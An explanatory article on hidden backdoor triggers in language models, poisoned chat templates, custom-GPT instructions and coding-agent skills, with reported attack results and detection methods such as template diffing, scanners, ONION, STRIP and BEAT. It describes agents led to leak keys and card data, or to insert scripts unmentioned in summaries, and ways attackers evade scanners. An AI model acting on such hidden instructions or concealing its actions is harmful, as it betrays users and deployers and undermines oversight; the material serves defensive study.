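# Detecting and removing hidden triggers in language models and prompts built by others

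## What a backdoor trigger is and what a deployer can check

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a language model. The model works normally until its input contains a trigger, which may be a word, a phrase, a topic, a writing style or a circumstance such as the date. It then does what the attacker chose, which is called the payload. Researchers first planted such triggers in machine-learning classifiers, years before chatbots were in general use.

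Backdoors have become a bigger problem because most organisations that run a language model did not train it. Training is expensive, so people download finished models, modify them and share them again. An attacker who compromises one popular model reaches everyone who uses it or a model derived from it. A deployer is a person or organisation that runs a model or prompt made by someone else. The deployer has to find or disable a backdoor without knowing its trigger or payload, and often without knowing whether one exists.

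### Two behaviours in one model

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of being next. Software picks one, appends it and repeats the process. The model's weights, usually billions of numbers, determine these probabilities, and training sets the weights. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples to specialise the model or change its style. Many people fine-tune with an adapter, a small set of added weights that leaves the original model unchanged. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). An adapter's maker can distribute it as a separate file or merge it into the model.

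Since a model has a distribution over possible answers, the definition of a backdoor has to compare distributions. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a backdoored model as one that follows a conditional policy. With x for the input, y for the output and T for the trigger:

*p*(y | x) = *p*ₜ(y | x) if x contains T, and *p*ᵦ(y | x) if it does not.

Here *p*ᵦ is the baseline behaviour and *p*ₜ is the behaviour the attacker wants. A test without the trigger can reveal only *p*ᵦ.

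A coding assistant asked for a login page can write the database query safely, by keeping the visitor's input separate from the command, or unsafely, by pasting the input straight into the command, which lets an intruder rewrite the query. In an invented example, the safe version has a probability of 0.98 and the unsafe one 0.02 if the prompt mentions the year 2026, but 0.05 and 0.95 if it mentions 2027. The year is the trigger and the insecure code is the payload. Anthropic's Sleeper Agents experiment of 2024 used a backdoor of this type. A deployer who tests the assistant all through 2026 sees only the behavior for 2026. Many deployers also put the current date into every prompt, so the backdoor would activate in January 2027 without further action by the attacker.

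In this example the payload is a tendency to write unsafe code, and that code differs from one request to the next. Other backdoors produce the same output every time, called a target text, which gives a defender something much more definite to search for.

### Jailbreaks, injections and malware

Jailbreaks and prompt injections resemble backdoors, but a deployer needs different defences against them. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that a model breaks its own rules, exploiting a weakness that training left by accident. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model will read while working, such as a web page or an email. The model is unaltered, and a careful reader of the input could in principle spot the instruction. A backdoor trigger need not contain an instruction. In a test described below, the security company ProjectDiscovery used the greeting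 "bonsoir, Elliot" as a trigger, and a reader could not tell from those words what they set off.

Malware in a model file is code that the host computer runs, regardless of what the model has learned. Microsoft distinguishes tampering with a model's code, for which ordinary malware scanners are the first defence, from poisoning its weights, where there is no malicious code to find. A case from November 2026 involved only malware. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the security firm JFrog found a supposed Llama model on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, whose files contained, instead of weights, a program for stealing passwords and keys. Anyone who loaded it with permission to run the publisher's code was exposed before any output was generated.

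### How a backdoor gets in, and at what price

The attacker with the least access only needs to place text where a developer will collect it for training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights) from scratch, on 6 to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, even though the larger models trained on more clean data. Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which would put the largest models out of reach. The experiments did not cover models as large as today's leading ones, which have far more than 13 billion parameters.

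An attacker who does the fine-tuning personally has an easier time. ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published in October 2026, gives the fullest account of the cost. The company fine-tuned an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7.6 billion parameters, on 500 clean examples and 125 poisoned ones. The final run took two and a half hours on one rented graphics processor and cost about $8, and the whole project cost less than $50. When the model was connected to OpenAI's Codex coding tool, the trigger phrase made it send out the passwords and keys of the software project it was working on. In the test set, the model produced the payload on all 50 prompts with the trigger and made the right tool call on all 50 clean prompts. The model contained only the address of a script, so whoever controlled that address could change the payload after release.

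ProjectDiscovery needed only 15 poisoned examples out of 1,500 to make a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, produce the payload on 75 to 98% of triggered prompts. The company considers its figures consistent with those of Souly and colleagues, but they are weak support. The larger model also had a harder task, choosing among eleven tools instead of two, so the two runs cannot separate the effect of size from that of difficulty.

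In *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, Goldberg used the trigger "summarize today's meetings", a request that an office worker might type every morning. Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that an attacker can use either a poisoned dataset or a poisoned checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) to run code on the victim's machine. In October 2026, the security company Pillar Security publicised BadEngram, another backdoor for open-weight models (The Datatech Times, *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs*, 2026).

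An attacker can also plant a backdoor without poisoned data by editing the model's weights directly. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, reprogrammed a handful of dormant neurons, units of the network that rarely become active, to detect a trigger and make the model output an attacker's command. In their longer agent tasks, six neurons were enough in a Qwen model and seven each in Gemma and Nemotron. The attacker must be able to overwrite the stored weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports Microsoft's warning that a stolen account or a compromised storage system would be enough, so models that a company built for itself are exposed too.

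An attacker's remaining route is to alter the prompt or the chat template, without changing the weights. A chat template is a small program shipped with a model that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* covers tests of such templates on eighteen open models.

### Cases outside the laboratory

The template route is the one that criminals are known to have used. On 26 November 2026 the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. The headline counts downloads as victims, though Düzgün acknowledges that the number of people may be lower. Three of the five models had a trigger. If the user's latest message contained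 the words "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction telling any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. These three accounted for 482 downloads, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Such a common phrase would have activated the trigger very often, so the attacker seems to have cared more about reach than about staying hidden.

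The other two models carried a Windows trojan at the end of the file, and their templates contained an instruction to open every reply with the command that unpacks the trojan. Because this happened whatever the user wrote, it was not a backdoor under the formula above. But the uploader first published the files with a clean template and added the malicious one days later, on 26 November, so a deployer who inspected the template on the first day would have found nothing wrong.

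Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November (Cornelißen, 2026, *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*), but a copy of one file was still available from Ollama, another distributor, where it showed 173 downloads. Nobody knows how many machines the attackers infected. For the three models with a trigger, a successful attack also required the model to obey the inserted instruction and the agent to have permission to act on it.

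Evidence of backdoors in model weights still seems to consist of demonstrations and one unresolved suspicion. In October 2026 the AI company Cohere asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a detection rule. The model instead tried to upload a test string to a storage address on Alibaba's cloud, even though it had just reasoned that it would use no tools. Cohere's sandbox blocked the connection. *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (Check Point, 2026) replayed the moment 64 times. Two weeks later Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, treated the attempted upload as established and the backdoor as unproven. That is about as much as one strange act can establish, because a backdoor is a difference between the distributions of a model's outputs with and without the trigger, and a confused agent may produce the same single output as a backdoored one.

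Microsoft has not seen attackers use the neuron-editing technique either, Pogorelec writes, but they would have many models to hide it in. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in the name, which means someone has edited the weights to remove the model's ability to refuse requests. Individuals upload most of them, and some have been downloaded millions of times. Malspark's scan does not establish how many contain backdoors, because the tool it released checks templates and stray bytes but not weights.

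### What a defender has to work with

Which checks are possible depends on what the deployer can get hold of.

| Access | What it allows | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Sending prompts and reading the answers | The backdoor stays invisible unless a prompt happens to contain the trigger |
| Token probabilities | Seeing how likely an answer was even if the model did not give it | Many hosted services reveal few of them or none |
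| Weights | Running the model without limit, watching its internal activity, altering it | A customer who rents the model over the internet does not have them |
| A reference model | Comparing the suspect with a trusted original | Honest fine-tuning changes the weights as well |
| Training data | Searching for the poisoned examples themselves | Publishers seldom release it |
| Knowledge of the feared behaviour | Testing for it directly, for instance for insecure code | The attacker may have picked something else |

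A deployer who has one of these does not necessarily have the others. Someone who downloads an abliterated model has its weights but perhaps no training data, while a company that fine-tuned a model itself may have all of them but no reason to suspect a backdoor. Defences differ a good deal in their unstated assumptions. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that many detection methods require examples that already set off the backdoor, knowledge of the attacker's aim, or the training of a whole new model. Their scanner, a tool for examining a whole model before use, needs only the model files.

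A reference model, where one exists, is very useful for detecting backdoors. According to Pogorelec's summary, Microsoft advises comparing every checkpoint with its stated base model, because ordinary fine-tuning shifts weights broadly while implanted neurons show up as large changes in a few places. When researchers asked advanced AI agents to audit the weights, the agents could spot such anomalies, but they needed the original model to do so reliably. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, adds that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". The comparison is also harder to interpret if the publisher has a legitimate reason for a small, concentrated edit. *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour* (2026) concerns this problem, where the same weights contain both a real repair and a second behaviour.

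### Measuring attack and defence

A backdoor's attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Its false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the payload appears. An attacker wants the false trigger rate close to zero because a payload that appears without the trigger exposes the backdoor. Small tests leave this rate uncertain. ProjectDiscovery's 50 correct answers on 50 clean prompts are statistically compatible with a false trigger rate of up to about 6%, which a busy deployer would notice within a day.

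A detector's false positive rate is the share of clean models or clean inputs that it flags. When backdoors are rare, this rate determines whether the detector is usable. On the 3.27 million repositories in Malspark's scan, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would raise about 32,700 false alarms alongside the five malicious models.

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate backdoored cases from clean ones without requiring a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly picked backdoored case scores higher than a randomly picked clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The backdoored model scores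 higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. But any threshold low enough to catch the third backdoored model also flags a clean one. A detector with a good ROC-AUC can therefore still raise more false alarms than a deployer can tolerate.

All these figures depend on who built the backdoor. Researchers usually plant their test backdoors in a standard way, and a detector may do well by recognising traces of that method. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the backdoor to evade it. This takes no special insight if the scanner is published, because the attacker can scan the model, change something and try again before uploading. A hundred attempts would cost $800 at ProjectDiscovery's price of $8 a run, and the deployer would see only the final model.

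The Malspark files follow the same pattern, more crudely. One of the two trojans was followed by about half a megabyte of filler, which, as Düzgün points out, defeats scanners that read only the last few kilobytes of a file. The other was compressed in a way that removed every signature an antivirus program would recognise.

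## Auditing prompts and chat templates written by others

Prompts and chat templates are text, so a deployer can look for a backdoor by reading them, which nobody can do with weights. In practice, few people read them. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how an attacker can exploit this. It grew out of the Pillar Security tests on eighteen models mentioned above.

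### How a chat template carries a backdoor

A language model has no built-in way to distinguish speakers. Chat software stores a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with a role. The system message holds the operator's standing instructions, and the other messages come from the user or the model. The chat template turns this list into text and puts markers around each message in the format the model learned in training. Most templates are programs in Jinja2, a small language with conditions, loops and text operations, because a template may also have to format tool calls or switch a reasoning mode on and off.

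The inference engine, the software that runs the model, executes the template at every request. The model then processes the template's output, which includes the user's words. Whoever wrote the template can therefore add to or change the prompt before any user text reaches the model.

Most people who run open models on their own machines use GGUF, a format that packs a compressed model and its chat template into a single file. The template is stored as plain text, separately from the weights, so an attacker can replace it with freely available tools without changing the weights. The original developers usually publish only the uncompressed weights, and volunteers make the GGUF files, so users routinely download them from strangers. Fogel and colleagues counted 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026.

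Write *C* for the original template, *m* for the conversation, *T* for the trigger phrase and *P* for the attacker's instruction. The backdoored template *C*′ produces:

*C*′(*m*) = *P* followed by *C*(*m*) if the latest user message in *m* contains *T*, and *C*(*m*) if it does not.

When the trigger is present, the modified template inserts the instruction *P* in the system position, before the operator's system prompt, where models have learned to give text the most authority. Without the trigger, the original and modified templates produce identical strings. This backdoor requires an exact text match, whereas a backdoor in the weights only approximates its condition and may fire on similar phrases. The addition takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may have hundreds.

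### Tests on eighteen models

Fogel and colleagues tested models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, under four conditions. They used a clean and a backdoored template, each with and without the trigger. In the first experiment, the trigger was "please answer precisely" and the payload was a plausible wrong answer. Each model answered 500 factual questions per condition. When the backdoored template and the trigger were combined, average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. When only the template or only the trigger was present, each model's largest change in accuracy was 1.7 percentage points on average. The wrong answers were fluent. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, a clean model answered the priesthood and a triggered one answered medicine.

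Individual models varied widely around these averages. Llama-3.1-70B answered only 0.2% of the triggered questions correctly, so it followed the hidden instruction almost every time, while Qwen3-4B still got 68% right. Within the Llama and Qwen 2.5 families, each larger model followed the instruction more fully than the next smaller one. Fogel and colleagues attribute this pattern to better instruction-following, but acknowledge that they have only a correlation. If they are right, upgrading to a more capable model makes a poisoned template more dangerous.

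In a second experiment, the payload was a web address the attacker chose. Triggered models included it in about 90% of answers when told to show it as a visible link, 81% when told to put the link in a hidden comment, and 67% when told to encode it. The address never appeared in the other three conditions. Three of the models gave similar results on all four inference engines tested (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), as expected, since each engine executes the same template.

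A poisoned model can do more harm when it can act. Fogel and colleagues connected one to Browser Use, an open-source web-browsing agent, and chose a trigger that any checkout form would contain. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the fictitious card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. It sent nothing in three trials that never reached a checkout. They also poisoned a coding model in OpenHands, a platform for software-writing agents. When the developer typed "make it production ready", the agent added a link to an outside script to the finished web page and did not mention it in its summary.

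### Why prompt-injection defences did not help

Such demonstrations involve a handful of trials, so the team also ran 3,868 episodes on two standard benchmarks for attacks on agents. On AgentDojo, the triggered payload succeeded in 61% of episodes with Mistral-8B, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, it succeeded in at most 0.8% of episodes.

AgentDojo's spotlighting defence puts delimiters around text from outside sources, such as emails and web pages, so that the model can treat it as data. It made no measurable difference because the attacker's instruction was in the system message before the agent fetched any outside text, so it was never inside the delimiters. Filters that screen the user's message for triggers have a similar problem, because the template adds the payload after they run.

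The second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, includes three defences of its own. One adds delimiters, one warns the agent to ignore injected instructions (instructional prevention), and one repeats the user's task after each tool result (the sandwich). The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

| Model | No trigger | Trigger, no defence | Delimiters | Instructional prevention | Sandwich |
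|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 3.5% | 83.0% | 78.7% | 36.2% | 82.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 15.0% | 33.5% | 29.5% | 23.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.0% | 15.8% | 11.5% | 17.5% | 16.3% |

Instructional prevention more than halved the attacks on Mistral-8B, but the agent's success at its legitimate tasks fell to zero, even when no attack was under way. Its warning had stopped the agent from following instructions in general.

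The table also shows that the attack's success varies more across models than the paper's summary suggests. GPT-OSS-20B chose the attacker's tool in 15% of episodes without any trigger, and the trigger only about doubled that rate. Qwen3-8B mostly did not comply. Fogel and colleagues traced nearly half of that model's failures to comply on AgentDojo to reasoning that never took up the hidden instruction, and another 28% to running out of tokens before it acted. They warn against counting this as a safety feature and expect a payload with the tool call already written out to succeed much more often.

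### Comparing a template with the original

The defences around the model cannot reach the payload, so the deployer has to inspect the template itself. The most direct check is to extract the template from the downloaded file and compare it line by line with the one the model's developer published. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that does this. An inserted condition appears as extra lines even if the attacker has disguised its wording.

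Auditors should extract the template from the file, because the web page may show a different one. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, the original disclosure from July 2025, warned that an attacker can make a repository display a clean template while the download contains a poisoned one.

The comparison also flags legitimate changes. Organisations edit templates to add their own system prompts, fix role markers or add safety rules, and a check that accepts only exact copies would reject all of these edits. Fogel and colleagues conclude that the false positive rate makes the method impractical at scale, but they do not measure that rate. The closest evidence comes from the software company Splunk. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson compared the template in the repository's metadata with the one inside the file for about 157,000 GGUF models listed on Hugging Face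 in January 2026. The mismatches were generally stylistic or adaptations to different software, and Hodgkinson found no malicious template.

How reassuring that is depends on how closely anyone looked. Hodgkinson removed duplicates and "structural noise" until about 50 templates remained to read, whereas Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates three months later. They probably defined "distinct" differently, and a method that merges near-identical templates could merge a poisoned one with its original. Still, 3,130 templates are few enough that a platform could review every one and then recognise approved copies automatically.

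The objection about scale matters little for a single deployer who has downloaded one model, because there is only one set of differences to read, and it is usually short. If the differences are hard to explain, the deployer can replace the bundled template with the developer's. The server program in the Browser Use test accepts a template from a separate file, so this takes almost no effort, and it removes the backdoor completely as long as the weights are clean.

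### Scanning for a suspicious pattern

Without a trusted original for comparison, a deployer has to judge a template on its own, and conventional security tools do not help much. Hugging Face checks uploaded models for known malware, unsafe file loading and other dangerous code. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models there and published a screenshot of one whose scan had finished without a warning. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT GGUF 101* describes a check for GGUF templates, but it also targets code. It runs the template in a sandbox and reports whether the sandbox blocked a forbidden operation, so it would miss a template that only adds a sentence to a prompt.

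Fogel and colleagues propose a scanner that searches for a combination of a loop over the messages, a condition that tests the user's text for a particular string, and a system instruction that depends on that condition. Each element has legitimate uses, but the three seldom occur together with phrases that claim authority, give a web address or demand secrecy. They report that the scanner would have caught both poisoned files they considered, but this is weak evidence because they wrote both the files and the rules.

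A broader test used *c4nary*, an open-source scanner that parses templates without running them. Its developer applied its most serious rules to 137,698 templates from Hugging Face, and they flagged 28 repositories. Twenty-four contained code-execution exploits, apparently for research or demonstration. The other four were also test or research files but contained behavioural backdoors, one of which told the model to insert a link and not to mention the hidden instructions. The developer reviewed all 28 and found no false alarms. After tuning, a second tier of milder warnings flagged 0.29% of models, down from 35%. At that rate, a person would have to read about 400 templates in a collection of this size, which is manageable.

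Nobody knows how many backdoors the scanner missed, because the developer had no independent list of poisoned templates to check against. The false positive figure is also biased low, because the developer fixed each type of false alarm and then measured on the same public catalogue.

An adaptive attacker can easily evade pattern matching. Fogel and colleagues note that an attacker can use the template language to encode the trigger, split the condition into pieces, or separate the condition from the instruction it controls. The attacker needs to know only what the scanner looks for, and can test each version offline for free. The paper does not measure how far detection would fall. *c4nary* can undo several standard disguises, but according to its documentation, it will miss a hidden instruction in unfamiliar wording because it recognises instructions by a list of expressions.

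Of the five malicious models that Malspark found, three had a trigger and fit the pattern. The other two issued their instruction unconditionally, so a scanner that requires a condition on user text would miss them. Comparing each model with the developer's original would have caught all five.

In *BadTemplate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) create a trigger without putting a condition in the template. Their template adds the same English sentence to every system prompt, telling the model to assign a certain label to any text that contains a certain word. The model checks for the word, so the template contains no test of the user's message for a scanner to find. When they put the sentence directly into the system prompts of three commercial models, the attack success rate was above 91% on all five classification tasks. It varied far more on open models. This version is easier to notice in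 one respect, because the sentence is in every prompt and a deployer who prints the finished prompt for any request will see it. With the conditional template, the printout looks normal until someone types the trigger.

### Signatures and the platforms' response

A cryptographic signature would spare the deployer much of this guesswork. If a developer signed each template, any change would invalidate the signature, and an organisation could sign its own modified version. Pillar Security calls for signed templates, and Fogel and Hofman have proposed making the template a separate, signable item in CycloneDX, a standard format for listing a software product's components. Signing would also have exposed the Malspark uploader's switch from clean templates to malicious ones.

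A signature shows who wrote a file and whether it has changed since, but not whether the author is honest. The Malspark uploader could have signed the malicious templates too, so accepting any valid signature gives a deployer little protection. Signing works only if the deployer also keeps a list of trusted signers, which is harder to do when covering the volunteers who make most GGUF files than when covering a handful of large developers.

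The platforms have shown little urgency. Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. A week later the company decided that it was not a vulnerability in its system and planned no immediate change, though it said it would consider the issue in future versions. LM Studio, a desktop program for running models, replied on the day it received the report that users are responsible for reviewing and trusting what they download. The position seemed much the same seventeen months later. In the summary of a talk at a November 2026 conference of OWASP (2026), a software-security foundation, Fogel and Hofman still describe the template as the one component that none of Hugging Face's automated scans check. Hugging Face disabled the five malicious repositories that month, but only in response to those particular files. The speakers also announced their own scanner, which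 combines fixed rules with a classifier trained on a large collection of templates, but they gave no error rates for it.

### Instructions for customised assistants

A deployer can open a GGUF file and read its chat template. But many companies let people build an assistant by writing instructions for an existing commercial model, then share the assistant without revealing the instructions. OpenAI's custom GPTs are the best-known example, with more than three million created. Only the platform can audit the hidden instructions, so everyone else has to examine the assistant by asking it questions.

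Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) were the first to plant backdoors this way, in *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs*. Their instructions told the model to give a fixed answer if the input contained a certain word, began with a certain kind of clause, or concerned a certain topic. On a spam-detection task, the word trigger worked every time on all six models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. They proposed two defences and reported that both weakened the attack. One analyses the intent of the instructions sentence by sentence, and the other tries to neutralise them.

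Those models are now old, and newer ones are much better at spotting such crude instructions. In *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave instructions to GPT-5.4 and asked it to label them "backdoor" or "no backdoor". It caught all three of Zhang's types in all five repeats and flagged no clean instructions. It missed two subtler attacks, which interfere with the model's reasoning steps, 20% of the time. The customised assistant missed those two 40% of the time when asked whether it had a backdoor itself. Five repeats are too few to establish a low false positive rate, but the detection result is an advance.

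This result also contrasts sharply with *BadTemplate*, in which Wang and colleagues asked an older model, GPT-4o, to judge templates that contained one of the same sentences Zhang had used. GPT-4o flagged none of them in 35 of 40 combinations of model, task and trigger type, and its best detection rate was 80%. It flagged no clean templates either, but the test included clean templates from only four models. GPT-5.4 may simply be better at detecting such sentences. But GPT-4o also had to find one bad sentence in a page of template code, while GPT-5.4 was given only the instructions, and no test has separated the two explanations. A deployer who uses a model as an auditor would do well to extract the English text from the template first.

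Chen and colleagues then tested an attacker who prepares for the audit. They had one language model write backdoored instructions for coding assistants and revise them repeatedly, using feedback from the target model on whether the text looked suspicious, whether the assistant still did its normal job and whether the backdoor worked. The attacker needed only ordinary query access to the target, with no training and no manual rewriting for each task. Up to 100% of the backdoored instructions escaped detection, compared with at most 40% for the earlier attacks. In one task, an assistant meant to find security flaws would declare code safe if it contained a particular kind of syntax error. An instruction about how to handle malformed code can look reasonable, which is presumably why an auditor lets it pass.

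Some poisoned prompts have no trigger. *System Prompt Poisoning* (2025), by Guo and Cai, describes attacks that corrupt the system prompt and so harm every later conversation. Blunt false instructions worked across all the tasks and models they tried. Misleading worked examples were effective on number comparisons, and became more effective as a session went on. Flawed reasoning steps succeeded mainly on complex tasks with no obvious method. Ordinary testing is much more likely to catch these attacks than triggered ones, because the damage is present whatever the user types.

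### Skills and rules files for coding agents

Coding agents use text written by others on a larger scale, in the form of skills. A skill is a package of instructions, example code and scripts that an agent loads when given a certain kind of task, such as editing a presentation. One public marketplace listed more than 631,000 skills in March 2026 and required no security review. The task triggers the skill, and the agent often has permission to run commands on the user's computer.

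*Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that hides payloads in a skill's example code instead of giving the agent an order. Agents treat such examples as the approved way to do the job, so they copy them and run the result. A language model generated 1,070 poisoned skills from 81 handmade samples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code never carried out a plainly worded malicious order, but it executed the payload of 2.3% of the skills and wrote out the malicious code of another 11% without running it. Across eight pairings of model and agent software, the agent at least wrote out the malicious code for between 11.6% and 33.5% of the skills.

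The software around the model made a large difference. GLM-4.7 executed 2.4% of the payloads in Claude Code, which has its own permission checks, and 27.1% in OpenHands, which relied on the model's judgement. Sonnet 4.6 went from 25 executions in Claude Code to 115 in OpenHands, so the results do not support Qu and colleagues' argument that a well-trained model makes the surrounding checks nearly redundant.

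SkillScan, a scanner that examines skills without running them, flagged 90.7% of the poisoned set. Of the 99 skills it missed, 27 (2.5% of the total) also got past the models. Most of those 27 looked like compliance reports or routine configuration. Qu and colleagues ran the scanner only after generating the skills, so an attacker who tested each skill against it beforehand would probably do better. They also tested no harmless skills, so the false positive rate is unknown and the 90.7% is hard to interpret.

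Adding a second reviewing model from another company may help more than adding rules. In Claude Code, each of three models let through between 13% and 20% of the skills, but only 1.6% got past all three. The 1.6% figure also comes from skills that nobody had tuned to get past all three models.

Text files inside a software project can do similar damage. Rules files, for example, tell a coding agent how to work on the project. Pillar Security compares its earlier "Rules File Backdoor" with the template attack because people mistake both kinds of file for harmless configuration. Qu and colleagues found a related weakness in Google's Gemini CLI, which Google confirmed. When the tool ran in an automated build system, it automatically trusted the project folder, and a settings file there could approve commands in advance.

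The makers of all four agent tools in the study acknowledged the problems, and two released fixes. OpenHands added a warning to its system message that text from a project is untrusted, after which the agent refused all three attacks that had previously succeeded. Three attacks are a small sample, but the approach makes sense for skills and rules files, because the agent software knows where they came from and can label them before the model reads them. It cannot label an instruction added by a chat template, because the template adds it after the software has assembled the prompt.

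## Screening incoming prompts for triggers

A deployer can screen each prompt before the model answers it, which helps because a backdoor in the weights leaves no text to audit but its trigger usually has to arrive in a prompt. Since the deployer does not know the trigger, a filter has to check for a side effect that triggers share. The earliest filters for language checked for words that did not belong in the sentence.

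### Deleting words that do not fit

Qi and colleagues published ONION in 2021, when a typical trigger was a meaningless string such as "cf" dropped into a sentence. Such a string makes the sentence improbable, and a small separate language model can measure by how much. The measure is perplexity. If the model gives the *n* words of a sentence the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is the *n*th root of 1/(*p*₁ × … × *p*ₙ). A perplexity of 10 means that each word was about as hard to predict as a draw from ten equally likely words. ONION deletes each word in turn and gives it a score, which *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) sets out as:

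*f*ᵢ = perplexity of the whole sentence − perplexity without word *i*.

ONION scores each word by how much deleting it lowers the sentence's perplexity, then removes every word whose score exceeds a threshold. In an invented five-word sentence, each word has a probability of 0.1, so the perplexity is 10. Inserting "cf", which has a probability of 0.00001 and lowers that of the next word to 0.01, raises the perplexity to 68. Deleting "cf" brings it back to 10, so "cf" scores 58. Deleting a word whose probability "cf" did not change leaves "cf" in a shorter sentence and raises the perplexity to 100, so that word scores −32. ONION removes "cf" and keeps the rest.

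Now suppose the trigger is an ordinary word with a probability of 0.05 that doesn't change the probabilities of the words around it. The perplexity rises only to 11.2, so the trigger scores 1.2, and a threshold low enough to remove it would also remove harmless words from most prompts.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that ONION cut attack success rates by more than 40% on average on the small classifiers of its day, while lowering accuracy by about 1%. It did poorly in later tests. In *UniGuardian*, Lin, Lao and colleagues (2025) used ONION's highest word score to flag whole prompts, and the ROC-AUC was 0.58 to 0.71 for the trigger "cf" and 0.29 to 0.41 for the trigger "I watched 3D movies". The second result is worse than guessing, probably because a fluent phrase lowers the average perplexity of the prompt around it. An attacker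 who knows only that such filters exist can choose a trigger made of ordinary words with no extra effort.

### Disturbing the prompt and watching the answer

A filter can also detect a trigger by its effect on the model. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) does this for image classifiers by laying other pictures over the incoming image and recording how the predicted class changes. A normal prediction depends on the image's content, so it varies as the overlays make the image harder to recognise. A trigger that survives the overlays keeps forcing the same class.

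Entropy measures how much the labels vary across altered copies of an input. If the copies fall into class *c* with frequency *q*_c, the entropy is −Σ *q*_c log₂ *q*_c. Suppose a spam filter receives ten altered copies of a message. If it labels five as spam and five as harmless, the entropy is 1 bit. If it labels all ten as harmless, the entropy is 0, and STRIP flags the message. An obvious advertisement without a trigger may also get the same label ten times, so the threshold for flagging has to allow for easy cases.

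The test suits classifiers because they choose from a short list of labels. A chatbot can word the same answer in many ways, so its outputs vary with or without a trigger. Many payloads also vary with the request. For example, a common type of backdoor stops the model from refusing harmful requests, so its output depends on what the user asks for. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe before You Talk*, tried an adapted STRIP on this type by adding an unrelated question about flying a kite to each prompt. The scores of triggered and clean prompts overlapped heavily. STRIP's approach should still work on a backdoor that always produces the same text.

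Rewriting the prompt is a cruder use of disturbance. The deployer might, for example, translate it into German and back to try to remove the trigger. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) reports that this method removed many triggers that consisted of a sentence structure. Yi and colleagues used it as a detector, comparing the model's answers before and after translation. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean prompts, it caught between 31% and 76% of triggered ones, depending on the test set. Against a sentence-structure trigger, its ROC-AUC was only 0.66. Rewriting is also a poor defence where the trigger is part of the meaning. A good translation of "summarize today's meetings", the trigger in Goldberg's demonstration, would preserve the request and therefore the trigger. A looser translation might remove the trigger, but it would also change what honest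 users asked for, which matters a great deal in code or contracts.

### BEAT: adding a question the model should refuse

Backdoors of this type can make a model give many different harmful answers, but they must all first stop it from refusing, and refusals look much alike. Yi and colleagues' own filter, BEAT, therefore joins each incoming prompt to a harmful question, called the probe, and checks whether the model still refuses.

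1. The deployer takes a pool of harmful questions (ten in the experiments), asks the model each one several times and keeps the question with the most consistent answers. This is normally one that the model always refuses.
2. The model answers this probe ten times. BEAT keeps the first ten tokens of each answer and stores them for reuse.
3. When a user's prompt arrives, BEAT appends it to the probe and again collects the first ten tokens of ten answers.
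4. A small text-embedding model converts each opening into a vector, so that openings with similar meanings lie close together.
5. BEAT computes the distance between the two sets of answers and blocks the prompt if it exceeds a threshold.

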